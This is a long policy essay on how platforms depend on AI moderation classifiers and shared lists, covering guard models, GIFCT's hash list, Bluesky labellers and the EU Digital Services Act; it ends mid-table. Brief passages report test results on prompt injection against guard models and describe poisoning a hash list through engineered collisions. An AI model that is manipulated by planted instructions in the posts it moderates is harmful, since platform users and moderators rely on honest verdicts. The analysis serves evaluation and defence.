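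Neumann and colleagues argue that models should only assist the people who decide appeals, because people should be able to contest a moderation decision and a language model cannot take responsibility for one. A second supplier could still help reviewers decide which appeals to read first. They could start with those on which the two classifiers disagree, which probably contain more mistakes, as long as they eventually reach the rest.

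### What it costs to switch

All these arrangements assume that a platform can introduce another classifier without great difficulty. The best-documented estimate of how long switching takes comes from DoorDash, which answered questions from two US House committees about its use of Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. The estimate covers AI software in general, so it is only a rough guide to moderation.

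A platform that changes classifier has to set new thresholds, which means having moderators label posts. Measuring precision to within five percentage points takes about 360 flagged posts for each category if precision is around 62%. Measuring recall requires reading many more posts because violations are rare. If recall is around 80%, the same margin of error requires about 250 violations, and on a platform where 2% of posts break the rules, moderators would have to read about 12,000 random posts to find them. A hobby forum will probably skip this work and accept the supplier's default thresholds.

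A platform that switches language models needs new instructions as well as new thresholds. gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight moderation model, can take a whole policy, but Mistral's Shieldstral answers one yes-or-no question at a time, so a platform switching to Shieldstral has to break its policy into questions. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, says that Shieldstral works better with detailed policies than with terse ones. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes in principle, but Neumann and colleagues point out that it requires people with different kinds of expertise.

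Users will notice a switch to a new classifier even if it is just as accurate as the old one. Suppose each wrongly removes 5% of permitted posts. If their errors are independent, the new classifier will remove 4.75% of permitted posts that the old one would have allowed, and allow another 4.75% that the old one would have removed. If the two share the same verdicts on half of the posts and err independently on the rest, each figure is about 2.4%. The platform then has to explain to some users why a kind of post that was acceptable last month no longer is. It can reduce the disruption by running both classifiers for a few weeks and having people review the posts on which they differ.

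### What open weights change

A downloaded open-weight model stays the same until the platform changes it, and its maker cannot switch it off. The platform can retrain the model on its own moderators' decisions. It can also let outside auditors test the exact version in use as often as they like, which researchers studying Hive could not do.

An auditor can discover what an openly available model does with a given post but may not find out why, because nobody can read a model's rules off billions of parameters and the files do not include the decisions that shaped its training. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* criticises OpenAI for releasing gpt-oss-safeguard without publishing the policies and examples that guide OpenAI's own safety systems.

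Fixed versions also become outdated. A model trained in 2026 will not recognize coded insults that emerge in 2028 unless someone explains them in the policy or retrains it. A platform that wants a better version still depends on the maker to release one on terms the platform can accept.

A platform that lacks the machines or engineers to run an open-weight model can rent one from a hosting company. It then depends on the host for access, but it can move the same model to another host, and the scores should barely change if the settings stay the same. Open-weight models are therefore particularly good for standby arrangements, because the platform can switch to a second host during an outage without setting new thresholds.

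Open weights let anyone modify a model, but they do less to increase the number of companies that make large models. Llama Guard is built on Meta's Llama, ShieldGemma on Google's Gemma, and gpt-oss-safeguard on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many products inherit the defaults of the same few makers.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a "research preview" in October 2025, in two sizes called 120b and 20b. The model writes out its reasoning about the platform's policy before giving a verdict. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, even by a social network that competes with OpenAI.

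OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to apply several policies to a text at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal system and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general model that the larger one is based on.

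These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy. With five policies, for instance, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right for only about 47% of texts. On two simpler tests, the small model did at least as well as the large one, with F1 scores of 0.83 on an older OpenAI moderation dataset and 0.80 on ToxicChat. A platform with limited money probably loses little by choosing the small model.

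The written reasoning helps reviewers, but platforms should not copy it directly into notices to users. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content and language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

Users may also be able to manipulate the verdict. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models produce a phrase that their instructions forbade. The small model resisted in 51% of cases and the large one in 73%, both worse than the general models they were built from. The models were acting as chatbots in this test, a use OpenAI advises against, so the figures don't measure how often a post could manipulate a moderation verdict. They are still a good reason to test a system with posts that contain hidden instructions.

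Written reasoning takes a lot of computing because the model generates hundreds of short pieces of text (tokens) for each decision. In some of its product launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of all computing to safety reasoning. OpenAI sometimes shows content immediately and finishes the check in the background, so it can still intervene later. A forum could do the same, but users could see harmful posts until the check finished.

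### Smaller models and ROOST's shared tools

Newer open models avoid much of this cost by answering without written reasoning. Shieldstral, which Mistral released in the summer of 2026, has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Given a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", it returns the probability that the answer is yes. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, it handles images as well as text. Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B, released in May 2026, accepts long policies and is fast enough for busy services, according to ROOST (2026). But only subscribers can get the version that handles images, so a platform that wants it depends on Zentropi again.

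Ponak reports that most open safety models released in 2026 let customers supply their own policy. This is a clear improvement on fixed lists of harms, but it makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A model can score well because its built-in judgement happens to match the test's rules, then fail when a platform's rules differ. Shieldstral averages an F1 of 0.849 on text safety benchmarks, according to Mistral, but scored 0.13 on random Bluesky posts.

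ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) collects these models and provides supporting software. It started in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord founded it, so large technology companies also back this shared alternative. But platforms can run ROOST's tools themselves and would keep their copies if the founders stopped supporting it.

By late 2026 organisations were using these tools for real moderation. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that Osprey, the rules engine, handles more than 50 million events a day at services including Bluesky. Coop, the review console, reached version 1.0 in June 2026 with a focus on child safety. ROOST bought the original software from Cove and made it free. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* presents Coop as an option for small teams, such as Kyodo, that cannot afford a commercial vendor. ROOST also promises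 to keep versions without AI available, though how long it supports them will depend on its policy for older releases.

Coop and Osprey make it easier to change classifiers because platforms can keep their review queues and enforcement rules. Platforms can also share written policies through what ROOST calls policy packs. A forum could edit another community's self-harm policy, which takes less expertise than writing its own. But if thousands of forums used the same pack unchanged, it would make their decisions more uniform, even if they used different models.

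### The dispute over Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and American companies use them widely. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of such use. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to the House report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

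The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) published that report on November 20. They call the trend a security risk and compare it to the spread of equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The report's 12 recommendations also include an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

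The comparison with Huawei is weak on the difficulty of removal. DoorDash's longest estimate for replacing one model was six months, whereas network operators had to replace physical equipment over years. The comparison is stronger on hidden dependence. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own-brand Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised it. A moderation vendor could do the same, and its customers would not know which company's model was behind the moderation decisions.

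Some of the chairmen's security concerns have little to do with moderation. They warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open model and use it for cyberattacks, but that risk exists whether or not a forum uses the model to screen comments. They also worry about exposed data, though the committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

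Their concern about censorship is more relevant. When the committees began investigating Airbnb, lawmakers complained that Chinese models "manipulate what they say and suppress what they do not" (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*). Tests of chatbot answers partly support this complaint, since the Chinese models tested were more evasive about China than the others. Whether these models also misjudge other people's posts about China is still untested.

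Opponents of restrictions stress the lack of good substitutes. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones, and the chairmen themselves want the United States to build a competitor. In July, the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley overwhelmingly opposed proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether the government could carry out such a ban at all. Copies already downloaded would be particularly hard to recall.

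China could also restrict the supply of openly available models. The chairmen note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance openness against control. President Xi Jinping called for both in a July 2026 speech. If China did restrict supply, platforms could keep using the models they already had but might not get later versions.

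Losing Chinese models would probably hurt moderation less than some other uses of AI. On random Bluesky posts, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 did as well as Qwen 3.5. But losing Chinese models would leave fewer developers to choose from, which matters when several models vote on a decision. Choi and colleagues included a Qwen model in their vote because they wanted models from different developers. A platform worried about Qwen's treatment of Chinese politics could give it one vote in three and leave it out of decisions about posts on that subject.

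## Open standards, shared lists and user choice of moderator

A platform that changes supplier has to rewrite some of its software as well as choose new thresholds, because suppliers return results in different forms. One classifier might return "hate: 0.83" and another might return the word "likely" with a code number. A standard for format would specify how to write such a result, including how to identify the post, the category and whoever issued the verdict, while a standard for substance would define what counts as hate speech.

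A common format makes suppliers easier to replace and still lets them judge posts differently. If three suppliers use the same format, a forum can switch between them by changing an address in its settings, though it still has to test the new classifier on its own posts. If appeals also had a common format, listing the post, the rule, the classifier's version and the user's explanation, a forum could send them to a second supplier without writing new software.

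Common definitions would make suppliers even more interchangeable because their verdicts would be more alike, but platforms would then gain much less from having a choice of supplier. Suppose ten suppliers adopt a definition of hate speech that covers every use of an anti-gay slur. A support forum for gay men would get the same wrong removals from any of the ten. Whoever wrote the definition would control how all ten judge hate speech, even though the market would look competitive.

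Shared lists are worthwhile for some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, where platforms have no good reason to disagree and a shared definition helps them act quickly. The case for sharing weakens as reasonable people disagree more. Terrorist material is a hard case because almost everyone wants platforms to remove a livestreamed murder, but people disagree about what glorifies terrorism.

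### A shared list of terrorist material

Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It is now a non-profit and, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), had 39 members at the end of 2025. TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic joined that year, while X, formerly Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work.

GIFCT runs a hash list that held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. They represented about 329,000 distinct images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. The list works as follows:

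1. A member finds, say, a propaganda video on its service and computes the video's hash.
2. If the video meets GIFCT's criteria, the member adds the hash to the list, with labels describing the content. It does not share data about the user who posted the video.
3. Other members compare the hashes of their users' uploads with the list.
4. A member that finds a match decides what to do under its own rules.

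Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can see the list. GIFCT's report names 23 companies and services that use the list or are connecting to it, including YouTube, Facebook, Discord and Dropbox.

The list's methods for computing hashes are standards for format, and its criteria for adding hashes are a standard for substance. The criteria originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added material from attackers who film or livestream their violence, and it later added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda.

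About 92% of the hashes have a label for the type of behaviour. Of these, 76% concern the glorification of terrorist acts, 16% graphic violence, 6% recruitment and instruction, and 2% credible and imminent threats. Most of the list therefore falls into the category that is hardest to define. Context matters less for the 13% of hashes linked to particular attacks, since members can add those only after GIFCT's board formally declares an incident.

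### When an entry is wrong

If a member mistakes a human rights group's footage of a bombing for propaganda and adds its hash to the shared list, any member that blocks matches automatically will stop the group from uploading the footage. Other members cannot recreate the footage from the hash, so they may be unable to check the entry until somebody uploads a copy to their own service.

Members can record whether they agree with an entry, and the member that added it may then remove it. By the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback, most of it favourable. Members did not choose these hashes at random, so their feedback is weak evidence about the other 98%. GIFCT (2022) announced a first review of a sample of entries, which is a better method, but a small sample cannot rule out many errors across the whole list. If reviewers checked 1,000 random items and found no mistakes,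 the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 1,200 of the 408,000 items.

The human rights group would have to appeal to each platform separately. GIFCT requires its members to accept appeals, but restoring the footage on a platform does not automatically delete the entry. Members sometimes delete entries because they no longer have the original file. An entry kept without that file is very hard to check.

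An outsider might also corrupt the list deliberately. Gorwa and colleagues describe how someone could alter an image that appears to show banned material so that its perceptual hash matches that of a harmless image, such as a company's logo. If a member added the altered image to the list, other members' systems would start flagging the logo. Human reviewers would catch this quickly, but a system that blocks automatically might not.

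### Content cartels

The best-known criticism of such cooperation is legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), which warns that platforms could jointly set the limits of online speech without answering to anyone, and that this would be as bad as an unaccountable monopoly. A user who dislikes one platform's rules can usually try another, but switching doesn't help if both block the same files.

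Douek also asks in the essay what could make cooperation legitimate, and does not call for an end to it. In a later presentation to the US National Academies, Douek described several faults in GIFCT's list: outsiders could not see its contents, "glorification" had no clear definition although it covered 72% of the database, and there was no way to remedy mistakes. Platforms also removed material worldwide under their own terms of service, without a court finding it illegal. Douek feared that the method would spread from terrorism to other subjects, such as influence operations, and that governments would make membership compulsory in practice.

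GIFCT replies that its members don't decide together. It says it does not dictate how members use hashes or enforce their rules, and its 2025 report adds that a new entry triggers no automatic action on another member's platform. This is a good answer for members that review every match, but a much weaker one for a member that blocks matches automatically, as Facebook did after the Christchurch attack, because that member has in effect accepted another company's judgement in advance.

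Since Douek's essay, GIFCT has added two elected members to its board. START, a terrorism research consortium, recommended ways to make the list more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. These changes may reduce the secrecy, but mistakes remain hard to correct because outsiders still cannot search the list and members decide whether to delete their own entries. GIFCT could fix much of this by letting independent reviewers check random samples against the original files and publish the error rate for each label.

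### Common lists of harms

Guard models also depend on shared lists of hazard categories. MLCommons, an industry-backed non-profit, maintains AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots that covers 12 types of hazard, including violent crime, hate, defamation and self-harm. Meta based the categories in recent versions of Llama Guard on MLCommons' list. A common list lets buyers compare models on the same harms. Hartmann and colleagues praise MLCommons for keeping numbered versions of its benchmark and involving industry, academia and civil society.

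But these lists serve different purposes. The table shows where each list would probably put an ordinary insult unrelated to the target's race, religion or similar characteristics, such as "you're an idiot".

| List | Main purpose | Category for the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective's attributes | Readers' comments | Insult |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | General moderation | Harassment |
| Bluesky's labels | Social media posts | Rude |
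| MLCommons' hazards | Testing chatbots | None |
| GIFCT's criteria | Terrorist material | None |

A chatbot benchmark has good reason to leave out rudeness, but the omission becomes a problem when a platform uses a guard model trained on the benchmark's list to moderate arguments between people. This omission may help explain why Llama Guard 4 passed many rude posts in the Bluesky tests.

Perspective's definition of toxicity became a standard without anyone agreeing to it. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw's labellers could mark a comment as toxic if it met just one of these two conditions, so the classifier learned a broader definition than the published one. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful, because in an experiment the paper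 cites, removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

AI developers then built this definition into other systems by using Perspective to filter training text and test models. Because Perspective flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, filtering with it removed a disproportionate amount of such text. Tests that used Perspective could not detect the loss, since they would count the same language as toxic. A published, versioned standard with a process for objections would have made the problem easier to correct, though it would not have prevented it.

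### Middleware

Another proposal is to let users choose who moderates what they see. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed this in the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* (2020). They worried about the power of a few large platforms over political debate, but doubted that breaking up the companies would solve the problem, because users would probably gather on one dominant network again. They proposed middleware, software from independent providers that labels, filters or ranks a platform's content for users who choose it. One person might pick a newspaper's filter and another a church's, while both stay on the same network as their friends.

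Middleware would let users choose a moderator separately from a platform, so someone who dislikes a forum's classifier could switch classifiers without leaving the forum. But the proposal mainly protects readers. If a popular provider hides an author's posts, the author still loses the audience that uses that provider, although everyone else can see the posts.

Daphne Keller, a lawyer also at Stanford, supported the aim but raised several practical objections in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). A provider that filters a user's feed has to see posts by the user's friends, including friends-only posts, and those friends never agreed to share them with the provider. Each provider would also have to bear the cost of repeating much of the same work, such as finding people who can judge posts in dozens of languages. It was unclear who would pay, since platforms would not want to share their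 advertising income and people are used to free services.

Bluesky avoids the privacy objection because its posts are public, but a network with private posts could not avoid it so easily. The cost objection still applies to Bluesky, whose users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, or about 2,700 a minute. At the speed Majumdar and colleagues measured for Gemma 4, a provider that checked every post against a full written policy would need about 55 copies of the model. Ten such providers would need about 550 copies to check the same posts. A provider can spend far less by screening posts with a smaller model first, or by checking only posts that users report.

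### From a signed label to a hidden post

Bluesky opened its labelling system to outsiders in 2024. It is the largest working example of something close to middleware. Anyone can run a labeller, which is a service that attaches labels such as "rude" or "spam" to posts and accounts. According to Bluesky and the technical specification, AT Protocol's *Labels*, a label reaches the user in these steps:

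1. The labeller sets up an account and publishes its server's address and a public key, a code that others can use to check its signature. It also describes each label it uses, along with a default effect: hide the content, show a warning, or do nothing beyond displaying the label.
2. It examines posts from the network's public stream or from users' reports. People, an AI model or a vote can make the decision.
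3. It writes a label containing its own identity, the address of the post, a short value such as "spam", and the time. It can add an expiry date or restrict the label to one version of the post.
4. It signs the label with its private key and publishes it.
5. An AppView, a server that collects posts for apps to display, checks the signature and stores the label.
6. When a user opens the app, the app asks the AppView for posts and lists the labellers whose labels it wants. The AppView sends back the posts with those labels attached.
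7. The app applies the user's settings, so one person may see a post that the app hides from another.

A labeller withdraws a label by publishing a second one that cancels it. Cancelling a label does not assert its opposite, so withdrawing "spam" doesn't certify a post as genuine. Users can report a post to any labeller they subscribe to and appeal through the same system, but labellers do not have to accept reports.

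The specification mostly standardises the format of labels. It barely defines what they mean, so two labellers can use "rude" for different things, though there is a small common vocabulary for pornography, violence and general warnings. The signature proves who issued a label and that nobody altered it, but not that the label is right.

Even so, the specification limits users' choice by strongly advising labellers not to put scores in labels. A labeller that follows this advice must decide whether a classifier score of, say, 0.83 for hate is high enough for a label. Its subscribers cannot choose a stricter or more lenient threshold unless it publishes separate labels for likely and possible hate.

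The Bluesky app always applies the company's own moderation, so other labellers can only add to it. Users can adjust many of the company's labels, but they cannot restore a post that the company has taken down.

Bluesky also runs labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with local law. Singh and colleagues found that these apply automatically to people who connect from those countries, and that users cannot change the labellers' settings. Only the German, Turkish and Brazilian ones had issued any labels, 115 in total. The number is small, but it supports the warning in the Global Network Initiative's *Exploring Human Rights Due Diligence in Community Moderation Models* (2025) that government demands can still influence networks that divide moderation among their users.

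### How much people use the choice

Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies?*, counted 307 active labellers on Bluesky in April 2025. Independent labellers had issued 34.5 million labels, about 74% of the total, and Bluesky's own had issued 12.3 million.

These totals overstate the role of independent moderation, because many labellers do something else. According to Turner's *How to use Bluesky Labellers*, the most popular one in an unofficial directory gave people badges for role-playing games. Another marked accounts whose owners had attended private schools. The programmer Simon Willison saw that it could be abused but noted that only subscribers could see the labels.

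Bluesky keeps subscriptions to labellers private, so the number of people who use them is unknown. This protects users from pressure over whom they trust, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring whether a few labellers dominate. Singh and colleagues expect independent labellers to have limited reach because users must subscribe to them, while Bluesky's own service covers everyone from the start. That service leaves many harmful posts for others to label. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, it had labelled only 22% of those that the researchers considered harmful.

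Blocklists provide better data because subscriptions to them are public. A blocklist is a list of accounts that one user compiles, and anyone who subscribes to it stops seeing those accounts. Sokoto and colleagues found 39,589 lists, but 56% had no subscribers. About 2.5% of Bluesky's 34 million users, or roughly 860,000 people, subscribed to at least one list, while 12.6% had blocked someone individually.

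Subscribers were highly concentrated on a few lists. The 100 most popular lists, created by 79 people, accounted for 66% of subscribers. Elsewhere the paper gives 70% for a group of no more than 30 lists, perhaps because it counted subscribers differently, so the exact share is uncertain. When a creator adds an account to a list, every subscriber blocks it automatically, so the creator of a popular list can single-handedly change what all its subscribers see.

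The researchers suspect that many entries are wrong, partly because 31.7% of the listed accounts had never posted. This is weak evidence, since a spam account can bother people just by following them. The researchers also cite complaints from users who say they were listed by mistake.

User choice on Bluesky therefore did not prevent concentration, though it made leaving a list easier. Subscribers can drop a bad list without moving to another network or choosing new thresholds, but people whose accounts are on it must persuade its creator to remove them.

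Critics of middleware also worry that people will use it to shut out their opponents. Six of the 15 most popular blocklists were political, with titles such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts", and together they had about 720,000 subscriptions. However, blocking had little effect on who followed whom, and the blocked accounts did not become less active or less popular. These estimates, which come from observed behaviour rather than an experiment, suggest that blocklists mainly change what subscribers see and rarely silence the people on them.

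### Ten requirements for a shared measuring tool

Researchers need a common tool to compare results, so user choice does not solve the problem that Perspective's closure creates for them. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the research community should own its measuring tools and propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. The first five are technical and the others concern governance. The table pairs each requirement with a fault in Perspective or in how people used it.

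| Requirement | What a successor should do | The problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record a fixed version of the model for every result | Jigsaw retrained it without a public list of changes |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Researchers used toxicity scores to study hate speech and political incivility |
| Contextuality | Consider the speaker, the target and earlier messages | It scored short texts in isolation |
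| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree | Its scores reflected the model's own confidence |
| Multilinguality | Test and report on each language separately | An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97 |
| Independence | Belong to no vendor and stay separate from what it evaluates | Developers used it to filter training text and then to grade the models |
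| Transparency | Open the model, data and labelling instructions to auditors | Outsiders could measure its biases but not trace their causes |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and record disagreement | Jigsaw set one definition for everyone |
| Accountability | Publish independent audits and the corrections that follow | Users had to rely on Jigsaw to correct faults |
| Sustainability | Spread funding so that no single departure ends the service | It depended on one company |

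Some of these requirements conflict. The tool would need personal information about authors and their targets to judge context, and publishing details about the labellers could compromise their privacy too. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risk but do not solve it.

If communities disagree about what is toxic, the legitimacy requirement could also make a single shared score impossible. The paper proposes building several tools for specific purposes under shared governance, instead of one general toxicity classifier. That would avoid much of the danger of a common standard for what counts as toxic, because researchers could compare results within each definition without treating any definition as universal.

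The paper finds that no existing classifier meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirements. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers only seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint meets neither requirement. Open-weight guard models can apply a definition given in the prompt, but the people who write those prompts rarely keep careful records of each version.

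This last criticism concerns how people use guard models more than the models themselves. A research group can save the model file, prompt and settings and publish them with its results. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using open-weight models with clear versions until a proper successor exists. The group would still need to test such a model against human judgements to show that it measures what the group claims it does.

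### Who might build and pay for shared classifiers

Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate what a successor to Perspective would cost, and they admit that nobody has found a lasting way to fund such work. Research grants usually end after a few years, but a classifier keeps needing new tests and labels as language changes.

They propose that three academic associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, first set up a permanent working group with its own funding. The group could also take over tools that companies retire. They suggest that Jigsaw could provide temporary funding. They attribute the lack of a successor less to technical difficulty than to universities rewarding academics more for new results than for maintenance.

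Governments already fund some relevant models. Singapore supports Sealion, the regional language model that did well in some of the Southeast Asian tests of hate-speech detection. But Sealion is a general model, so someone still has to turn it into a moderation service, maintain it and answer complaints.

Communities can also supply the judgements used to train a classifier. Sokoto and colleagues trained one model to predict whether anyone on Bluesky would block an account, and others to predict whether an account would appear on a particular blocklist. The general model reached an F1 of 0.72 but relied partly on how popular and visible an account was. The models for individual lists did much better and matched each community's norms more closely. A community could use such a model to suggest accounts for a person to check, but should not let it block accounts automatically, because it also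 learns the list creator's mistakes and grudges.

Running a service for a community takes money and trust. According to *Labeling Services Microgrants*, Bluesky set aside $10,000 for $500 grants to independent labellers and was no longer accepting applications as of 2025. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, one grant would pay a moderator for 25 hours.

One recipient was Aegis, which moderated mainly for LGBTQIA+ and other marginalised users. *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024) reported that Aegis was one of the two largest moderation labellers to close in June 2024. Users had accused its moderators of behaving badly and mislabelling accounts, and Aegis decided it had lost the community's trust. Its subscribers still had Bluesky's own moderation but lost the service that specialised in protecting them.

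## Legal duties on platforms and suppliers

Voluntary remedies last only as long as someone is willing to provide them, as Aegis's subscribers found. Laws can create duties that a company cannot drop, such as explaining a removal or hearing an appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places these duties on platforms, but almost none on the suppliers of their classifiers.

### One removal under the Digital Services Act

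Imagine that Leila, who lives in Lyon, writes in Arabic about her cousin's funeral on a social network with 80 employees and 3 million users in the EU. She calls him a "shaheed", a word often translated as "martyr". A supplier's classifier scores the post 0.97 for support of terrorism. The network automatically removes anything above 0.95, so it wrongly removes her post, even though its rules allow mourning.

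The final text of the DSA, which the Council of the EU published in 2022, requires the network to send Leila a statement of reasons no later than when it removes her post. The statement must say which rule the post allegedly broke and why, disclose any use of automation, and tell her how to challenge the decision. It does not have to name the supplier or the model's version. A lawyer might argue that the score of 0.97 is among the "facts and circumstances" that the network must disclose, but the DSA doesn't mention scores. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the DSA as in force, and a correction published in March 2026 does not concern the English version.

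Leila has at least six months to complain to the network free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the network may not rely solely on software to make it. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal commentary, this wording seems to let staff oversee the system without examining every complaint. On that reading, a second classifier could reject most complaints as long as someone qualified monitored the results.

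If the network rejects her complaint, Leila can go to any certified dispute settlement body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If Leila wins, the network pays the body's fees, but the body cannot force the network to restore the post. She can also go to court, although Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that judges have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue the largest platforms for breaching the DSA itself.

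The supplier takes no part in this. Even if Leila wins, the network has to restore only one post, and the classifier may keep scoring the word as before. If she published the same text on four other services that use the classifier, she would have to complain to each one.

She would also have fewer rights on a smaller service. Platforms run by micro and small enterprises, roughly those with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, must still give users a statement of reasons, but they are exempt from the DSA's rules on complaints, dispute settlement and yearly reports. The European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026) overstates this exemption when it describes the DSA as covering most platforms "except micro and small enterprises".

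The European Commission has begun to enforce the right to complain. On November 30, 2026, it made commitments by Meta legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Facebook and Instagram users who challenge a removal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Someone in Leila's position could then explain what "shaheed" means in her post. Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains unsolved.

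### What platforms must publish about errors

Leila's network must publish a yearly report on its moderation, including indicators of its automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The DSA itself doesn't define these figures, though the Commission can prescribe templates for the reports. In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier wrongly flagged 9,800 and missed 4,000 violations. A platform could report an error rate of 1.4% (the share of all decisions that were wrong) or 38% (the share of flags that were wrong).

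Only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break down their accuracy figures by language, and they must do so only for the official languages of EU member states. Arabic is not one of them, so a platform could comply fully without revealing how often it wrongly removes posts like Leila's.

Medium and large platforms must also send their statements of reasons to the Commission's public database. Each record names the platform and gives the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and whether software found the post or made the decision. Researchers can use these records to compare how much platforms say they automate, but they cannot tell which supplier's classifier removes the most posts, because the records have no field for the supplier or the model's version.

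The database also does not contain the removed posts. A researcher cannot run Leila's text through another classifier or find out whether other networks removed it too, and so cannot calculate a homogenization ratio from the records. Missed violations leave no record, because the platform took no action that required a statement.

The database might still offer indirect clues. If five unrelated networks reported 40% more automated removals for terrorism the day after a supplier retrained its classifier, a shared supplier could explain the rise, but so could a terrorist attack the day before. Researchers could test the supplier explanation by checking whether networks with other suppliers reported the same rise, but few networks disclose whose classifier they use.

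### Risk assessments, audits and researchers

The largest platforms must assess every year how their services could cause "systemic risks", including harm to free expression and media pluralism. They must consider their moderation systems and any regional or linguistic aspects, so the assessment should cover a purchased classifier that misreads Arabic.

The DSA requires platforms to make risk assessments "specific to their services", which makes it harder to cover a fault that several platforms share. If three large platforms used the same classifier, each would have to consider its effects on its own users, but it isn't clear that any would have to consider the effect on someone whom all three had shut out. A regulator could argue that losing every alternative makes the harm more severe, and platforms must take severity into account. But a platform can't assess this unless it knows which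 classifiers its competitors use.

The DSA provides for a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across the largest platforms. The second came out on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released second report* (2026). Such a report could identify a shared classifier as a common cause of these risks, but the small services most likely to share one do not have to submit assessments. At the end of 2025, Bluesky was below the EU's size threshold, so these rules did not cover its reliance on Hive.

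Independent auditors must check the largest platforms every year. The platform must give them all relevant data and answer their questions, but the DSA gives auditors no express right to test a supplier's model. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the auditors must record what they could not examine and why. The platform can remove confidential details from the published audit report, but regulators receive the full version.

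Approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. If a platform does not have access to the data, it may ask the regulator to change the request, but it must suggest an alternative. A platform could easily lack access to a supplier's training examples or older model versions. The Commission has enforced these rights. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstacles to researchers' access to data.

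Under the DSA, regulators have direct powers over a supplier only when they investigate a platform. The Commission, which investigates the largest platforms, can demand information from any business that may know about the suspected breach, inspect its premises and require explanations of its algorithms. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, can also demand information from such a business and have its premises inspected, including when they investigate smaller platforms.

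| Duty or power under the DSA | Platforms covered | What it can reveal about a supplier |
|---|---|---|
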